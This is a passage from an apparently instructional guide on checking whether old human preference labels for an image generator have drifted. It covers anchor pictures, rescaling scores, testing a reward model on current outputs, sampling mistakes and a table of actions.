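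For a fixed number of repeat scores, using more anchors usually gives a more precise estimate of the average shift than having more people score each anchor. Suppose the difference between a person's two scores for the same picture has a standard deviation of 0.9 across people, and the true shift has a standard deviation of 0.3 across pictures. With 800 repeat scores, the standard error of the average shift is about 0.06 if 20 people score each of 40 anchors, and about 0.10 if 80 people score each of 10 anchors.

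Some anchors may shift differently from the others. Exam designers often remove such questions, but Li (2012), in *Examining the Impact of Drifted Polytomous Anchor Items on Test Characteristic Curve*, warns that the remaining anchors may no longer resemble the exam. Clauser (2015) notes that removing the outliers can make the comparison more accurate, but that the usual methods offer no objective rule for choosing which anchors to remove.

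When the anchors are pictures, there is another reason to keep those whose ratings shift more than the rest. If ratings of glossy anchors drop by a full point and ratings of the others by 0.2, the difference may be the change in taste that the team is looking for. The team should examine the glossy anchors separately and calculate the overall shift both with and without them.

### Putting old and new scores on one scale

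The team can convert an old score to the current scale with the anchors' averages and standard deviations:

converted score = new average + (new SD / old SD) × (old score − old average)

Suppose the anchors averaged 3.4 in January with a standard deviation of 1.0, and 3.0 in October with a standard deviation of 0.8. An old score of 5 is 1.6 standard deviations above the January average, so it becomes 3.0 + 0.8 × 1.6, or about 4.3. An old score of 2 becomes about 1.9. The standard deviations should come from each picture's average over many people, because noise in individual ratings would inflate them.

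This conversion preserves real improvements in the generator because it uses only unchanged pictures. For example, January's generator might average 3.5 on January's scale, which converts to 3.1 on October's. If October's generator averages 3.6 in October, the gain is about half a point, although the raw averages differ by only 0.1.

Using regression to predict new scores from old ones would be a mistake. With a correlation of 0.54 and an average of 3 both times, regression predicts a new score of 4.1 for an item that first got a 5, even if standards haven't changed, because it allows for chance in the old score.

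The same approach works for "both are bad" verdicts, as it did with unchanged models on Arena. Chen and colleagues advise platforms to report both adjusted and unadjusted figures.

### Checking current outputs

Old labels can pass all these tests and still be of little use for the current generator's pictures. To check for image shift, the team fits a reward model to the old choices, leaving out the audit pairs, and then compares the model's predictions with new choices on both old and current pairs. The current pairs should come from prompts that users write now.

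A fall in accuracy doesn't prove image shift, because current pictures may simply be closer in quality. The short-gap repeats help to correct for this. Suppose the results are:

| | Old pairs | Current pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Short-gap repeat rate | 68% | 62% |
| Highest possible accuracy (p) | 80% | 74% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 72% | 60% |
| Share of settled preferences that the model predicts correctly | 87% | 70% |

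The last row is (accuracy − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1). If the reward model had still predicted 87% of settled preferences correctly, its accuracy on current pairs would have been 68%. So about 4 points of the 12-point fall come from the pairs being closer, and the other 8 come from the model predicting settled preferences less accurately on the new pictures. This split is approximate because the model probably makes most of its mistakes on near-ties.

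### Common mistakes

Old agreement between people should be compared with new agreement between people, measured from the two newcomers per pair. It is a mistake to compare it with how often individuals agree with their own earlier labels. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, annotators labelled techniques of social influence in text. Agreement between them, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.319 before their main work and 0.327 after it, while individuals agreed with their own earlier labels at 0.442 on average. A team that recorded 0.319 and then got 0.442 by retesting individuals could wrongly conclude that its labels had become more consistent. It could also miss drift, because people can change their minds quite often and still agree with themselves more than with others.

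Another mistake is to choose audit items by their old labels without correcting for it. Suppose people accepted 80% of pictures and rejected the rest, and when they judge the same pictures again, noise alone makes them reverse one eighth of the acceptances and half of the rejections. The overall acceptance rate stays at 80%, and people repeat 80% of their verdicts. But if the team samples equal numbers of accepted and rejected pictures, people repeat only 69% of their verdicts, and the acceptance rate in the sample rises from 50% to 69%, as if people had become much more lenient.

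Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) show in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* that this kind of sampling can seriously distort both agreement rates and tests of average scores. Weighting each group by its true share corrects the expected values, but not necessarily the margins of error. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) found in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* that only an analysis that accounted for the sampling detected drift effectively.

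Choosing the items that people disagreed about causes a similar problem. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, the more two annotators had disagreed about a text, the more they changed their scores when they rated it again.

Standards from other fields can also mislead. For items worth two or three points, NCES calls for cross-year agreement within 8 percent of the earlier agreement between scorers, and a kappa above 0.7. If 8 percent means percentage points, a fall in agreement from 68% to 61% would pass, even though it implies that 19% of preferences have reversed. The same 7-point fall from 95% would imply that only 8% had. Choices with a 68% repeat rate would fail the kappa test even without drift, because their kappa is only 0.36 when people choose each side equally often.

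### From audit result to action

There is no accepted threshold for how much drift is too much, because it depends on what new labels cost and how much harm a wrong preference would do. The team should look at the whole range for d. In the example, it runs from about 8% to 31%, which is too wide for the team to decide whether to keep most of the labels or replace many of them. Even if both repeat rates were 68%, 1,000 pairs per group would be too few to rule out a reversal of 11%. Ruling out a reversal of more than 5% would take about 5,000 pairs per group.

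| Audit result | Action | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Full-gap and short-gap repeat rates are close, with a narrow range for d, and the reward model does well on current outputs | Reuse | Train on the old choices as they are |
| Choices hold up, but scores for the anchors have shifted together | Re-anchor | Keep the choices and convert the scores |
| People have changed their minds modestly about many kinds of picture | Discount | Give the old choices less weight than new ones |
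| Reversals, or the reward model's errors, are mostly in one kind of picture | Relabel a part | Collect new choices for that kind, using current outputs if image shift is the cause |
| Old choices predict new ones little better than chance, even for strong preferences, or the reward model is close to guessing on current outputs | Retire | Stop training on the old labels, but keep some pictures as anchors |
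| The range for d includes both negligible and serious drift | Decide later | Have people judge more pairs, especially ones with strong preferences |
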